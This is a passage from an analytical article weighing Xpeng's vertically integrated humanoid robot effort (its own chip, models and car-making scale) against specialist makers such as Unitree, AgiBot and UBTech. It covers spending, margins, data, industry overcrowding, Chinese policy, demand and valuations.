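Engineers most often argue that a team that controls the chip, model and robot joints can tune them together and remove delays that no supplier would notice. The robot should then do more per watt or make fewer mistakes, but the table has no row for either. The best evidence is Xpeng's faster software for Orin-X, but Xpeng achieved that gain on another company's chip, so Unitree could hire people to do the same.

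Xpeng is better protected than a specialist robot maker against a chip supplier that delivers late or favours a larger customer, but it remains exposed to its foundry, memory prices and US export rules. A specialist has none of Xpeng's influence over the chip. It can switch to Huawei or D-Robotics if Nvidia's chips become unavailable, but would have to rewrite much of its low-level software. For a company that makes a few thousand robots, protecting its supply this way may cost less than developing its own chip.

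Shared tools give Xpeng less of an advantage over specialist robot makers than they would have a few years ago, because Nvidia now provides robot makers with a simulator and a base model. Xpeng's thousands of car engineers are harder for those companies to match.

The strongest argument for Xpeng is the scale of its car business, mainly because it gives the company more money for research. Xpeng spent nearly 3 billion yuan on humanoid research in 2026. Unitree would spend about 500 million a year at its third-quarter pace, and Yicai Global reports that UBTech expects to spend more than 700 million in 2026. Xpeng's budget for one robot is more than twice what these two leading competitors together spend on all their research. Unitree plans to put 2.02 billion yuan from its share sale into robot models, about as much as Xpeng spent on its driving model in seven months.

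Xpeng's car production helps less with the parts that make a humanoid expensive. Unitree is a smaller company but has the advantage of scale in joints, the component a humanoid uses most. Wang Xingxing said in October that Unitree makes several hundred thousand joint motors and modules a year, according to a summary on 胡's page. Xpeng has built hundreds of thousands of cars but is only starting to make joints in quantity.

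### The case for specialising

AgiBot, a robotics specialist, started five years after Xpeng began working on robots but reached the market first. 快科技 reports that AgiBot's revenue grew from 300,000 yuan in its first year to more than 60 million in its second and over 1 billion in 2025. AgiBot sells wheeled, half-humanoid, humanoid and four-legged robots, so it can supply customers who prefer wheels, whereas Xpeng has concentrated on one elaborate two-legged robot.

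Prices support the same conclusion. Unitree brings in less than 195,000 yuan per humanoid, but its gross margin is still about 50%, so it isn't selling at a loss to win customers. With that margin, it could cut its prices by a fifth when Iron arrives and still have a gross margin of about 38%. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Unitree, because the G1 is much smaller than Iron and has simpler hands. UBTech's full-size robots are closer to Iron in size and bring in three times as much revenue each, but UBTech still loses money.

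The choice of chips matters most in the cheapest robots. A 20,000-yuan computer would cost half as much as an entire R1, so Unitree needs a smaller one for that robot. The choice also matters in premium robots because chips become outdated quickly. A specialist that starts designing a robot in 2027 can pick the best chip available at the time, while Xpeng will probably use Turing or its successor regardless of what Nvidia has released.

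Customer data is the advantage that could grow fastest. If 1,000 robots in customers' shops each recorded four useful hours a day, they would produce 4,000 hours, eight times as much as 100 data collectors producing five hours each. The maker would need the customers' permission, and the recordings would have to show useful work. A robot that performs the same dance every evening adds almost nothing after the first week. Most humanoids sold so far give repetitive performances like this or belong to laboratories, so the specialists' data lead is smaller than their sales lead. AgiBot's and UBTech's factory robots are an exception that should worry Xpeng, because they do useful work.

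Wang Xingxing thinks general-purpose large models could break through in physical AI, Caixin reported in October, which would weaken both business models. If a model from an AI laboratory could control any robot after a little practice, companies would compete on bodies, prices and service. Unitree would be well placed for that, and much of Xpeng's spending on models would have given it only a temporary lead. According to 孙, He Xiaopeng's answer is that success requires a good body, large-scale manufacturing and sales, high-quality data, and computing both on the robot and in the cloud. Of these, Xpeng has a clear advantage today only in computing.

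Counterpoint expects the advantage to shift from models and factory capacity to a complete loop of models, deployment, data and fast improvement. This supports the case for integration, but AgiBot already has this kind of integration. The loop requires robots working for customers and can run on any supplier's chip.

### Too many makers, too little work

China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to a Xinhua figure cited by Global Times. By Counterpoint's count, the top five companies shipped 86% of all humanoids over six months, which leaves about 3,100 for everyone else. Even if Chinese companies made all of these, the other 135 or so would have averaged 23 each. Few of them can survive on that volume without money from investors or local governments.

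In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said the country had more than 150 humanoid companies. It warned that very similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research. Wider government policy still encourages expansion. In 2023 the industry ministry set goals of mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027, and the recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 list embodied AI as a source of future growth. 中财网's *智元启动港股上市 人形机器人量产落地加速* (2026) lists new support from several local governments and an easier route to a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Local governments that each want their own robot company contribute to the overcrowding the commission warned about.

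Investors have kept the weaker companies going too. Caixin reported in July that dozens of robot companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong. Unitree's market value reached 281 billion yuan on 28 October, more than 100 times its annualised revenue for the first nine months. If such valuations collapse, companies that depend on selling new shares will run out of money first. Xpeng could then hire their engineers cheaply, but a collapse would also make it harder for Xpeng to raise more money for its own robot business.

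Demand for humanoids is growing, but mostly outside ordinary work. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, 杨 reports. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%. TechNode, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. The figures are compatible if "commercial" includes renting out robots for shows. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that growth has moved from demonstration orders and subsidised trials towards real commercial use. Caixin disagrees about Unitree's market, reporting that robots have not yet entered production on a large scale or shown their real value there, and Counterpoint's breakdown is more consistent with Caixin's account.

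Guiding visitors and shoppers, the job Xpeng has chosen for Iron, accounted for about 19% of shipments in early 2026, or roughly 4,200 robots worldwide in six months. At 1,000 a month, Xpeng would build 6,000 in the same time, so it would have to sell more robots than this whole segment shipped. That is conceivable in a market growing this fast, but it leaves little room for AgiBot and Galbot, which already sell to the same kind of customer.

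The long-range targets are harder to believe. He Xiaopeng's goal of a million robots in 2030 is twice the 500,000 humanoids that a forecast cited by TechNode expects worldwide that year. AgiBot wants revenue of more than 100 billion yuan by then, which would require selling 500,000 robots at 200,000 yuan each. Unless the forecast is far too low, at least one of the two companies will miss its target badly.

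Standards could decide which companies remain. Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that an industry committee considers standard-setting one of the sector's foundations. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework listing the standards that experts still have to write for computing, body parts, complete robots, applications, safety and ethics. Strict tests for falls, pinched fingers and emergency stops would probably suit Xpeng, which has experience with car regulation and has designed Iron to work near strangers. Standard connectors and joints would help specialists and their suppliers more than Xpeng, because a company could then assemble a decent robot from bought parts.

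### Where Xpeng ranks

Xpeng has no rank in humanoid robot sales. It used its eight robots at the Guangzhou motor show for its own work, and will do the same with its first production robots. AgiBot, by comparison, shipped an average of more than eight humanoids a day in the first half of 2026.

Xpeng is near the top in ambition and spending. Investors valued its robot business at $6.3 billion, or about 42 billion yuan. Unitree was worth about the same at its share sale, and AgiBot was seeking a valuation of 36 to 43 billion yuan in the summer, according to 钛媒体. Xpeng's robot business therefore got roughly the valuation sought for the market leader, though it had no outside robot sales. Its investors were buying the chip, the carmaking experience and He Xiaopeng's record, along with a robot that few people outside the company have tested.

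He Xiaopeng told investors in November that Iron's sales potential and gross profit could far exceed those of the most popular premium cars, DoNews reports. If Iron sold for 200,000 yuan at Unitree's current margin, each robot would earn about 100,000 yuan, four times the gross profit on an average Xpeng car. Xpeng delivered 20,000 GXs in the third quarter. To match the gross profit on that many average cars, it would need to sell about 4,800 robots a quarter, or 1,600 a month. The GX probably earns more than the average car, so matching its profit would take more robots. AgiBot, founded three years ago, already builds about 1,600 robots a month.
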